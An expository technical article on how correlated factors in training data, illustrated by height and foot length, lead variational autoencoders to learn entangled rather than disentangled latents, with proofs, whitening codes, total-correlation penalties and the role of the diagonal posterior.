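# How correlated factors in training data shape the representations variational autoencoders learn

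## Ground-truth factors, variational autoencoders and the meaning of "disentangled"

Foot length and body height are separate properties of a person, and we can imagine either one changing without the other. In real measurements the two rise together, so a large set of photographs contains many tall people with long feet and very few with short ones. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) uses this example to introduce the problem that a program that learns only from the photographs may end up with a single number for "size" where a person would want two.

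A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learn, without labels, to compress an image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and to rebuild the image from that list. The properties that produced the image, such as the size of an object, its colour or the angle of the camera, are its ground-truth factors. The makers of research datasets varied these factors on purpose and recorded their values, so researchers can check the latents against them. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to build VAEs whose latents match the factors one to one, which is called a disentangled representation. This would be useful because a user could read one latent as "object size", change it without changing anything else, or leave it out of a decision that should not depend on it.

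### How a VAE works

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which assumes that images arise in two steps. First, latents z are drawn at random from a prior distribution p(z). Then an image x is drawn from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on those latents. Training fits one network to model p(x|z) and another to infer latents from images.

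The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean μ and a width s for each latent. These describe a bell curve, or Gaussian, over the latent's possible values for that image. Together, the curves form the approximate posterior, q(z|x). This is a diagonal Gaussian, meaning the encoder does not output how latents vary jointly around their means. The model then draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each latent and sets z = μ + sε. This keeps z a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, so ordinary gradient training can adjust the encoder. The decoder takes z and outputs a distribution over images, which training compares with the original image.

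The usual prior gives each latent a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and makes the latents independent. It is called factorised because the joint density of the latents is the product of their individual densities. The prior has no adjustable parameters, so it stays the same whatever the training data.

For each image, training raises the quantity

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

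The first term, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the noise in z. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior distribution for this image is from the prior and is zero only when the two are the same. L(x) is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the image.

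With Gaussians, each latent adds ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²) to the KL term. A latent that has μ = 0 and s = 1 for every image adds nothing and carries no information. One with μ = 1 and s = 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, therefore describe the latents as noisy channels and the KL term as an upper limit on how much information they can transmit per image. They also slowly raised this limit in a simplified model that took the true factors of small 2D shapes as its input. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions had only the position right. Size was also right by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

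L(x) does not refer to the ground-truth factors. In another experiment by Burgess and colleagues, the images showed a single blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents. When the researchers multiplied the KL term by 150, the VAE used two latents.

### What counts as disentangled

Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that "disentangled" has no agreed definition. Some researchers require that a change in one latent correspond to a change in one factor, while others require that a change in one factor move only one latent. Träuble and colleagues use a formal definition that covers both. It assumes that the map from factors to latents is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and it counts the code as disentangled if the map's Jacobian is diagonal up to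 permutation. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which latent i changes as factor j changes and the other factors stay fixed. It is diagonal up to permutation if the latents can be reordered so that every off-diagonal entry is zero.

Take height h and foot length f, and two possible codes for them:

| Code | Latent | Rate of change with h | Rate of change with f |
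|---|---|---|---|
| A | z₁ = −3f | 0 | −3 |
| A | z₂ = 2h | 2 | 0 |
| B | z₁ = h + f | 1 | 1 |
| B | z₂ = h − f | 1 | −1 |

Code A is disentangled, even though its latents are in a different order from the factors and one of them decreases as its factor increases. Code B is entangled. Its first latent is something like overall size and its second is something like proportions. Code B still loses no information, because half the sum of its latents is the height and half their difference is the foot length. An entangled code can therefore be complete but useless for interpreting individual latents.

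(Rates of change make sense only for continuous factors. The factors in the test datasets come in steps, and some, like shape, have no order at all, so the definition is an ideal and the scores that researchers compute are approximations to it.)

The definition concerns how latents respond to factors. It doesn't require the latents to be statistically independent, and when the factors are correlated, disentangled latents can't be. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit. Suppose one latent encodes only shape and another only colour. If the first indicates a banana, the second probably indicates yellow, because most bananas are yellow. Latents can also be independent without being disentangled. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, noted that older techniques such as principal component analysis produce independent components that generally do not line up with the factors.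 When the factors are independent, disentangled latents are independent too, which made it easy to treat one property as a stand-in for the other.

### Two measurements: mutual information and the DCI score

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B) is the entropy of B, its average uncertainty, and H(B|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Suppose half of a population is tall and half short, and half has long feet and half short feet. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing foot length doesn't reduce uncertainty about height, and the mutual information is zero. Now suppose 45% of people are tall with long feet, 45% are short with short feet, and 5% fall into each of the mismatched groups. Height alone still has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who guesses height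 from foot length is wrong one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. Unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, mutual information captures dependence of any shape, and researchers studying disentanglement often use "correlated" for any such dependence.

Mutual information can also be measured between a latent and a factor. In the population of tall and short people, a latent that exactly copies height has 1 bit of mutual information with height, but it also has 0.53 bits with foot length, even though it does not respond to foot length at all.

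The second measurement comes from Eastwood and Williams, who proposed it in 2018 together with scores for completeness and informativeness, hence the initials DCI. Its disentanglement part measures how far each latent helps to predict only one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, computed it as follows. They encoded 10,000 images and, for each factor, fitted a predictor made of many small decision trees that had all the latents as input. From each predictor they read off how much each latent had contributed. For two factors and two latents the result might be:

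| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Foot length | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each column then shows how one latent's usefulness is divided between the factors. The latent's score is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, on a scale where an even split has entropy 1. The DCI disentanglement score is the average over latents, weighted by each latent's overall usefulness. It is 1 if each latent serves only one factor and 0 if each serves both equally. In the table, both columns have an entropy of 0.72, so the score is only 0.28, even though each latent has four fifths of its usefulness in one factor.

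Because the predictor can use all the latents, it is better at handling a latent that copies height. If a second latent exactly copies foot length, a tree that predicts foot length uses that latent and doesn't need the height latent.

### Six methods and three datasets

The later experiments compare six variants of the VAE. All of them keep the reconstruction term and put more pressure on the latents.

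- β-VAE, from Higgins and colleagues, multiplies the KL term by a constant β, usually larger than 1. With β = 1 it is the ordinary VAE.
- AnnealedVAE, from Burgess and colleagues, holds the KL term close to a target and raises the target during training, so that room for new factors opens up gradually.
- FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, proposed, adds a penalty on the total correlation of the latents, a quantity that is zero only when they are independent. A third network estimates it.
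- β-TCVAE penalises the same quantity, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, estimate it directly from each batch of training images.
- DIP-VAE-I, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, penalises any covariance between the encoder's means μ and pushes the variance of each mean towards 1.
- DIP-VAE-II applies that penalty to the latents z with their noise included.

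The difference between the means and the noisy latents matters because researchers usually take the means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally made the noisy latents less dependent on each other, as intended, while the means often became more dependent. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, since its penalty acts on the means directly.

All six methods push the latents towards independence over the whole dataset. This is a sensible way to look for the factors if they are independent too, as they are in the standard datasets. dSprites has 737,280 small black-and-white images of 2D shapes, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Shapes3D has 480,000 images of a coloured object in a simple room, one for every combination of 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 viewing angles and 10 colours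 each for floor, wall and object. MPI3D shows an object on a robot arm, and its factors include two degrees of freedom of the arm. In such a full grid, knowing one factor of an image gives no information about any other. Photographs of people would not normally form such a grid, because taller people tend to have bigger feet.

### Where correlation comes from

Factors can be correlated because one causes the other, as when the height of the sun determines the length of shadows in outdoor photographs. They can also share a hidden cause. Children are shorter than adults and have shorter feet, so age makes height and foot length correlated, and sex has a similar effect. The correlation may also come from how the data was collected. If a photographer steps to the left whenever the object is large, size and viewing angle are correlated in the pictures but not in the world.

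A VAE learns only from images, and a given pattern of factor combinations produces the same images whatever its cause. The cause matters when conditions change. A new photographer can remove the correlation between size and angle, and a population with different ages will show a different correlation between foot size and height, but shadows will still depend on the position of the sun. Träuble and colleagues motivate their work with the hidden causes behind foot size and height, but the correlations in their experiments come from selection, like the photographer's, because they sampled some combinations from the complete datasets much more often than others.

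Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for a code to separate two factors that go together in all its training data. The model may later be used on people of another age or sex, its users may want to change one property alone, and a fair decision about one property may have to ignore the other. All three uses fall outside the training distribution. Someone who only wants more pictures like those in the training set loses nothing when the latents mix, because one size latent is a compact summary and a model that keeps the correlation will generate realistic people.

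### From independent factors to correlated ones

The methods of 2017 and 2018 assumed independent factors, and their inventors acknowledged this fairly openly. Higgins and colleagues allowed for dependent factors in their derivation, but only by letting them "remain entangled" in a separate group of latents. Kim and Mnih conceded that their definition of disentanglement excludes correlated factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data, but argued that nobody had fully solved even the simple case. Chen and colleagues began with independently sampled factors and added a small test with correlated ones, on synthetic faces.

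Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They proved that without assumptions about both the models and the data, unsupervised disentanglement is impossible even when the factors are independent. They listed as a limitation that all their datasets had independent factors and no confounding variables, so the largest study of the time did not test correlated factors such as foot size and height.

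That changed around 2020. Montero and colleagues removed certain combinations of factors from the training images and tested whether models could reconstruct them. In 2021, Träuble and colleagues published the first large study of correlated factors, with 4,260 models. At the end of that year, *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) described most research in the field as still assuming that factors were independent.

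The habit continues in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), which uses independent factors in its main experiments and tests correlated ones in an appendix. The older objectives also remain in use, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) presents a new method that includes β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases. Separation can fail even when attributes are labelled, and *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) traces such failures to correlations that the labels do not show.

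## Why fitting correlated data rewards mixed latents

In the earlier example of tall and short people, height usually matches foot length. A VAE's prior makes its latents independent, so if the model has learned one latent for height and another for foot length, sampling from the prior gives tall people short feet as often as it gives short people short feet. Half of the generated people are mismatched, compared with a tenth of the real ones. The model gives too much probability to rare combinations and too little to common ones, which lowers the likelihood of the training data.

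Träuble and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem, which they call Proposition 1.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Write c for the ground-truth factors of an image and p\*(c) for their true distribution. An image x then comes from a distribution p\*(x|c). The proposition rests on three assumptions:

- The prior p(z) is fixed and factorised.
- The factors are dependent, so p\*(c) is not the product of the factors' individual distributions.
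- There is a smooth map f\*, with a smooth inverse, that turns the factors' distribution into the prior. In other words, if c follows p\*(c), then f\*(c) follows p(z) exactly.

The proof shows that, under these assumptions, no disentangled model reaches the best possible likelihood, but at least one entangled model does. Other entangled models may still fit poorly.

The third assumption is less restrictive than it looks. For two continuous factors, one can usually build such a map by ranking each person's height among everybody and their foot length among people of the same height. The two ranks are independent by construction, and rescaling gives them a normal distribution. The first assumption matters more, because the proposition does not apply to a model that can learn a dependent prior.

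The proof starts from the average log-likelihood of the images, which equals a constant that depends only on the data, minus KL(p\*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)), the divergence between the true distribution of images and the model's. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises this divergence.

The next step moves from images to factors. Let f_θ be the map from factors to latents that the model has learned. Run backwards, it converts latents drawn from the prior into factor values, so the model implies a factor distribution of its own:

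p_θ(c) = p(f_θ(c)) · |det J(c)|.

J is the Jacobian of f_θ, and its determinant measures how much f_θ stretches a small region around c. Träuble and colleagues also assume that the model is perfect at turning factors into pixels, which means that its decoder first recovers c and then uses the true p\*(x|c). The only thing the model can still get wrong is how often each combination of factors occurs, and so

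KL(p\*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) = KL(p\*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)).

(Strictly, this needs images that reveal their factors. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and where images are ambiguous in this way the loss measured on images can be smaller than the loss measured on factors.)

Suppose the model is disentangled. Each latent is then a function of a single factor, zᵢ = gᵢ(cᵢ) after reordering, and the determinant is the product of the slopes of these functions. The prior is also a product, so p_θ(c) is a product with one term for each factor. Under the model, the factors are therefore independent, whatever the functions gᵢ are. Since the true factors are dependent, the divergence is greater than zero.

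If the model is not restricted to disentangled codes, it can set f_θ equal to f\*, which makes the divergence zero. The map f\* must be entangled, because otherwise the same argument would imply that the true factors are independent.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, reached a similar conclusion in parallel. They proved that methods with an independent prior fail to disentangle factors that cause one another, even when training includes labels for those factors. Their training loss is the usual generative loss plus a weighted penalty for disagreeing with the labels. The penalty pushes the model towards a disentangled code, but the generative loss is lower for a mixed one, so the result depends on the penalty's weight.

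### A tie for independent factors, a loss for correlated ones

The impossibility theorem that Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 also concerns the likelihood, but it describes a different problem. Even when the true factors are independent, the likelihood can't distinguish latents that match them from latents that mix them. Suppose the latents are independent and match the factors perfectly. We can convert each latent to its percentile, and each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. The joint distribution of the converted latents is the same in every direction, so rotating them doesn't change it. If we apply a rotation that mixes all the latents and then undo the two conversions, the new latents have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each new latent depends on all the old ones. A decoder that first reverses these steps will produce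 exactly the same images.

There are infinitely many such rotations, and the images provide no way to distinguish between them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data would not make this possible. The theorem covers only factorised priors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result probably holds for other priors.

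When the factors are independent, the disentangled model and countless entangled ones all achieve the best fit to the data. Some other feature of the training method could still favour the disentangled model, a possibility Locatello and colleagues left open. When the factors are correlated, there are still many optimal models, because rotating the latents of one gives another, but the disentangled model is no longer among them. Anything in the training method that favours disentanglement now has to outweigh a worse fit to the data.

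### How much worse the fit is

For two factors, the loss of a disentangled model has a simple form. If the model implies the distributions q₁ and q₂ for the individual factors, then

KL(p\*(c₁, c₂) ‖ q₁(c₁)q₂(c₂)) = I(c₁; c₂) + KL(p\*(c₁) ‖ q₁(c₁)) + KL(p\*(c₂) ‖ q₂(c₂)).

The last two terms vanish if the model matches each factor's individual distribution. The remaining term is the mutual information between the factors, written here as the divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their individual distributions. The best disentangled model loses exactly this amount per image, which is 0.37 nats in the population of tall and short people.

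As an illustrative calculation, suppose height h and foot length f are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Loss per image, in nats | Ratio of likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 3.20 |

The last column expresses the loss as a ratio of probabilities. At ρ = 0.8, the best entangled model makes a typical training image 1.67 times as probable as the best disentangled model does. The loss grows slowly when ρ is small and without limit as ρ approaches 1.

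The disentangled model wastes much of its probability on tall people with short feet and short people with long feet. One in 40 of the people it generates is more than a standard deviation above average in height and more than a standard deviation below average in foot length. In the true population, when ρ = 0.8, fewer than one person in 1,000 is like this.

### Two codes that lose nothing

An optimal code has to turn correlated factors into independent latents with standard normal distributions. Here are two codes that do so at ρ = 0.8:

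| Code | Latent | Rate of change with h | Rate of change with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | z₁ = (h + f) / 1.90 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sum and difference | z₂ = (h − f) / 0.63 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Height and remainder | z₁ = h | 1 | 0 |
| Height and remainder | z₂ = (f − 0.8h) / 0.6 | −1.33 | 1.67 |

The sum-and-difference code is a rescaled version of size and proportions. The height-and-remainder code stores height alone in one latent, and z₂ stores the difference between a person's actual foot length and the 0.8h predicted from their height.

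Both codes gain their 0.51 nats over the disentangled code z₁ = h, z₂ = f entirely from the determinant in the formula for p_θ(c). The average of log p(z) is the same for all three codes because it depends only on the variances of the latents, which are 1 in each. The determinant is 1 for the disentangled code and 1.67 for the other two, and the natural logarithm of 1.67 is 0.51.

Both codes are entangled. In the height-and-remainder code, the first latent responds only to height, so checking that latent alone might not reveal the entanglement. But raising it by 1 and decoding with z₂ held fixed increases foot length by 0.8 along with height, because z₂ records only how far foot length departs from the length expected for that height.

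Statisticians call this transformation whitening. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that infinitely many linear transformations whiten the same data and that they differ only by a rotation. The sum-and-difference code is an example of whitening by principal components. The height-and-remainder code is an example of Cholesky whitening, in which the order of the variables determines which one gets a latent that encodes it alone. The likelihood is the same for all whitening transformations, so if real VAEs consistently learn one of them, something else in the training must favour it.

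None of these codes comes very close to separating the factors. Kessy and colleagues identify the whitening transformation whose outputs stay as strongly correlated as possible with the original variables. Even with this transformation, at ρ = 0.8, each latent has a correlation of 0.89 with its own factor and 0.45 with the other.

Labels don't remove this conflict between independence and separation. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* proves that if two factors share information, forcing their latents to be independent makes at least one latent lose information about its own factor. In the paper's linear example, with noisy observations and ρ = 0.8, ordinary regression trained to predict the true factor values explains 91.9% of their variance. This drops to 69.8% if the two predictions must also be independent.

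Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, extend this to a ranking of linear codes learned from labels, based on the sum of the correlations between each latent and its own factor. In the height example, where the latents can be any linear mixture of h and f, this sum can reach 2 with no further constraint, 1.79 if the latents must be uncorrelated with each other, and 1.2 if each latent must be uncorrelated with the other latent's factor. They proved that this order never reverses in such linear problems, although ties can occur.

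The lowest total comes from requiring a latent for height to be uncorrelated with foot length, which can sound like disentanglement. Even a latent that copies only height is correlated with foot length, so removing that correlation removes part of the information about height.

### Total correlation and the cost of separation

The same loss appears inside the VAE's training objective. Chen and colleagues split the KL term, averaged over the training images, into three parts:

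average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Here q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset. To sample from it, one picks an image at random, encodes it and draws z. The derivation adds and subtracts the logarithms of q(z) and of the product of the q(zⱼ), then regroups the terms, which works because the prior is also a product. The first part is the information the latents carry about the image. The middle part is the total correlation, which for two latents is their mutual information. The last part measures how far each latent, taken alone, departs from its prior.

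Rescaling a variable does not change its mutual information with another. So if a disentangled code has almost no noise, the total correlation of its latents equals the mutual information of the factors, which is 0.51 nats at ρ = 0.8. The total correlation is close to zero for the sum-and-difference code and the height-and-remainder code.

An ordinary VAE counts this cost once. The methods designed to promote disentanglement count it more heavily:

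| Method | Treatment of dependent latents | Cost of a disentangled code at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | total correlation, once | 0.51 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | whole KL term times 4 | 2.0 |
| β-TCVAE, β = 6 | total correlation times 6 | 3.1 |
| FactorVAE | total correlation times (1 + γ) | 0.51 (1 + γ) |
| DIP-VAE-I and II | total correlation once, plus λ times the squared covariances | 0.51 + 1.28λ |

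The values of β are those Chen and colleagues used to compare the two methods on independent factors. The constants γ and λ weight the extra penalties. In AnnealedVAE, a disentangled code uses 0.51 nats of the KL target on redundancy, leaving less room for information about the image.

A heavier penalty works against disentanglement when the true factors are correlated. Chen and colleagues wrote that the penalty pushes a model towards statistically independent factors in the data, and that a heavier penalty should give a more disentangled code. But height and foot length are correlated, so the independent quantities a model can find are things like size and proportions, which each combine the two.

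A disentangled model can also reduce the penalty without mixing the factors, by adding noise to its latents. If noise makes up half of each latent's variance, the correlation between the noisy latents drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and their total correlation from 0.51 to 0.09 nats. The reconstructions get worse, and the means μ are still correlated at 0.8. A heavy penalty on correlated data might therefore produce mixed latents, noisy ones or some of both.

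### From the optimum to real training

Proposition 1 compares the best model of each kind, and training may not find either one. Träuble and colleagues wrote only that methods which optimise a lower bound on the likelihood "might" have a bias against disentanglement, and they treated the actual effect as an empirical question.

One reason for caution is that a VAE optimizes a bound on the likelihood, not the likelihood itself. Shen and colleagues write the VAE's loss, up to a constant, as the divergence between the encoder's and decoder's joint distributions of images and latents. This divergence is the sum of the likelihood loss from the proposition and the average mismatch between the encoder's posterior and the posterior that the decoder implies. The encoder can output only Gaussians with no correlation between latents, so the mismatch may vary from code to code. If it were smaller for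 the disentangled code by more than 0.51 nats, that code would have the lower total loss at ρ = 0.8 despite its worse likelihood.

A real decoder is also imperfect at turning factors into pixels. Its capacity is limited, and a code that is easier to decode can make up for a small loss elsewhere. That loss can be very small. At ρ = 0.3 it is 0.05 nats, compared with the 23.8 nats that Burgess and colleagues' simplified model needed for a single 2D shape. The proposition also assumes as many latents as factors, which a smooth invertible map between them requires, but Träuble and colleagues gave all their models ten latents, more than any of the datasets needs.

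Evidence also suggests that independence is only part of what shapes a VAE's latents. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) compares VAEs with normalizing flows, generative models built from a single invertible network. Flows with a standard Gaussian prior have the same total correlation term in their objective, yet they do not generally learn disentangled latents. Simon and colleagues conclude that a VAE's success on independent factors depends on a second pressure from the encoder's uncorrelated posterior. This pressure remains when the factors are correlated, and the proposition doesn't account for it.

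An early experiment is consistent with a mild version of the prediction. Chen and colleagues trained models on synthetic faces that varied only in pose, using four sampling schemes. One had uniform, independent factors, another had independent factors with uneven frequencies, and the other two had dependent factors. Under every scheme, some runs produced a disentangled code, but this was less likely overall when the sampling was uneven. β-TCVAE also did better than β-VAE under all four schemes, which would be surprising if its heavier weight on total correlation were the main influence.

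However, the factors in that experiment were only weakly dependent. Even the rarest combination of factors was a quarter as likely as the most common one, which limits the mutual information between two factors to 0.24 nats. This is less than half of the loss at ρ = 0.8, so the experiment could not show whether the other pressures still outweigh the reward for mixing latents when the correlation is strong.

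## What sets the direction of the latent axes

In practice, VAEs don't learn arbitrary rotations of an optimal code, even though every rotation has the same likelihood. Their latents often line up with recognisable directions, and when the factors are independent, those directions often match the factors.

The direction of the latent axes depends largely on the diagonal posterior, which keeps the noise in each latent independent of the noise in the others. Researchers probably adopted this restriction because it simplifies the computation, but it also makes the training loss lower for some axis directions than for others.

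### Principal component analysis

We can treat an image with 4,096 pixels as a point with 4,096 coordinates, and a dataset as a cloud of these points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight line through the middle of the cloud along which the points are most spread out. Each later line is the one with the most spread among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. These lines, called the principal components, point along the eigenvectors of the pixels' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

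The first two principal components summarize an image in two numbers with the smallest squared error of any linear method, but any other pair of axes in the same plane does equally well. So a linear autoencoder with no noise and no KL term will find the plane, but it may end up with any pair of axes in it.

### Why independent noise favours perpendicular effects

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed how a VAE's noise removes this freedom. Increasing one latent slightly changes each pixel of the decoded image by some amount, possibly zero. Together these changes form an arrow in pixel space, which is the latent's effect (one column of the decoder's Jacobian). Two effects are perpendicular, or orthogonal, if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero, as happens when the two latents change different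 pixels.

For two latents, the argument goes like this:

1. The noise in each latent shifts the decoded image along that latent's effect. Since the noise is independent, the expected squared errors simply add up to s₁²a₁² + s₂²a₂², where s is the width of the noise and a is the length of the effect.
2. Low noise has a price in the KL term. When both latents carry plenty of information, the price depends on the product s₁s₂, so we can hold that product fixed.
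3. The error is then smallest when the latent with the longer effect has less noise and both latents contribute equally. It comes to 2a₁a₂s₁s₂.
4. Rotating the latents changes the lengths a₁ and a₂, but not the area of the parallelogram that the two effects span. The product a₁a₂ is never smaller than this area, and it equals the area only if the effects are perpendicular.

For the same KL divergence, the rotation with perpendicular effects therefore gives the smallest error. Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a decoder with two latents and three outputs, where the latents' effects have squared lengths of 50 and 3. The smallest possible error from noise is 24.5 units. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees preserves their information but changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the error to 52.4.

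The proof extends to curved decoders, where the effects have to be perpendicular locally, around each image. It assumes that every latent is either active, with little noise, or passive, in which case the decoder ignores it. This assumption is realistic, since the KL term of a β-VAE on dSprites stayed within 3% of the value predicted by this assumption for over 90% of the training time. The proof is slightly indirect because it minimises the logarithm of the error summed over images, whereas a VAE minimises the error itself.

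Two perpendicular effects don't fix the axes if they are equally large, because rotating both gives another perpendicular pair that is just as good. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with a linear β-VAE on points from a square, using a score on which 1 means fully disentangled. Different runs learned different rotations, and the average score was 0.51. Stretching one side of the square by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and stretching it by 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

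*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best linear VAE with a diagonal posterior learns the exact principal components, provided no two have the same variance.

### Two later proofs

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, worked out the size of the mismatch between posteriors that separates the ELBO from the log-likelihood. With the best possible encoder and almost no noise in the decoder's output,

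ELBO ≈ log p(x) − [log a₁ + … + log a_d − log |det J|],

where a₁ to a_d are the lengths of the effects and J is the decoder's Jacobian. The bracket compares the same two quantities as step 4 above, the product of the lengths and the volume that the effects span. It is zero if the effects are perpendicular and positive otherwise, so it acts as a penalty, measured in nats. The proof needs an invertible decoder with as many outputs as latents. A VAE for images has far more pixels than latents, so the formula is a guide to such models and not a theorem about them.

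Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, allows more pixels than latents. The analysis starts from an exact identity linking the covariance of the best Gaussian posterior to the decoder's derivatives, averaged over the noise. A diagonal covariance then favours decoders in which the latents' effects are perpendicular and the strength of one latent's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others. Allen proves that these two conditions are equivalent to disentanglement. But the VAE encourages them only on average, only in the regions the posterior's noise covers, and partly only to a first approximation, which may be why some training runs disentangle and others don't. The identity also suggests that a larger β helps because it widens the posteriors, so the VAE encourages the two conditions over more of the latent space.

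Allen defines disentanglement as each latent controlling a *statistically independent* component of the images. This matches the usual meaning when the factors are independent. But when factors are correlated, as height and foot length are, the independent components are mixtures of them, such as their sum and difference. A VAE that finds these components perfectly is disentangled by Allen's definition, even though every latent mixes height and foot length.

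### Taking the diagonal posterior away

If the diagonal posterior sets the direction of the latent axes, a VAE without a diagonal posterior should learn axes that point in arbitrary directions. Three groups have tested this prediction, all on data with independent factors.

Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder output a full covariance matrix instead of a diagonal one, so the noise in different latents could be correlated. On dSprites, the disentanglement score of a β-VAE fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. Their measure of how far the latents' effects on the decoder's output are from perpendicular rose from 0.76 to 1.73, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder. Allen made the same change across a range of β. Disentanglement broadly increased with β when the covariance was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when it was full.

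Simon and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow, which can take almost any shape. They kept the architecture and training procedure the same and trained each model with ten random seeds. The β-VAE's average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. A flexible posterior can match the factorized prior more closely, so if independence alone produced disentanglement, the scores should have gone up.

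On Shapes3D, the standard deviation of the scores across seeds was 0.30 with the diagonal posterior and 0.04 with the flow. Some of the diagonal runs must have scored very well and others poorly, whereas the flow runs all scored poorly. The diagonal posterior therefore seems to make alignment possible without guaranteeing it.

(A flow changes more than the correlations in the noise, because the posterior no longer has to be Gaussian. The full-covariance test is narrower, and it points the same way.)

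### A two-pixel example

A calculation with hypothetical two-pixel images illustrates what happens to the axes when the factors are correlated. A person's height sets the brightness of the first pixel, and their foot length sets the brightness of the second. Both factors have variance 1, so they have equal visual effect. The VAE is linear, and its decoder assumes noise with variance 0.1 in each pixel.

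At ρ = 0.8, the first principal component is the sum of the two pixels, along which both get brighter together, with variance 1 + ρ = 1.8. The second is their difference, with variance 1 − ρ = 0.2. By the theorem of Lucas and colleagues, the linear VAE learns these two directions.

The model may not keep both latents. In the solution that Lucas and colleagues analyse, the squared length of a latent's effect is the variance along its component minus the noise variance. If the noise variance is larger, the best length is zero and the latent carries no information. They also point out that, apart from the learning rate, weighting the KL term by β has the same effect on training as changing the noise variance. The algebra gives a new noise variance of β times the original, so the model keeps a latent only if the variance along its component exceeds that value. This threshold is 0.1 when β = 1,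 which lets the model keep both latents, but at β = 4 it rises to 0.4 and only the latent for the sum remains. That latent represents size, so the model reconstructs everyone with average proportions.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Both survive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | β < 8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | β < 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | β < 2 |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.05 | β < 0.5 |

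At ρ = 0.95, even an ordinary VAE (β = 1) fails to encode the difference between the factors. In this example, raising β only removes the weaker axis and never turns the axes back towards the factors.

When the two factors have equal visual effects, the axes are their sum and difference at any positive correlation, however small. The model's bias toward these axes grows with ρ. At ρ = 0.05, the variances are 1.05 and 0.95, and in the experiment with the square, variances this close to equal gave unreliable rotations.

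The main axis points in a different direction when the factors have unequal visual effects. Suppose height changes its pixel twice as much as foot length changes its own. The main axis then lies about 23 degrees from the height pixel's axis at ρ = 0.8 and about 7 degrees from it at ρ = 0.2, compared with 45 degrees when the effects are equal. Raising the first latent by 1 at ρ = 0.8 increases height by 0.98 standard deviations and foot length by 0.85. At ρ = 0.2, it increases height by 0.99 and foot length by only 0.26.

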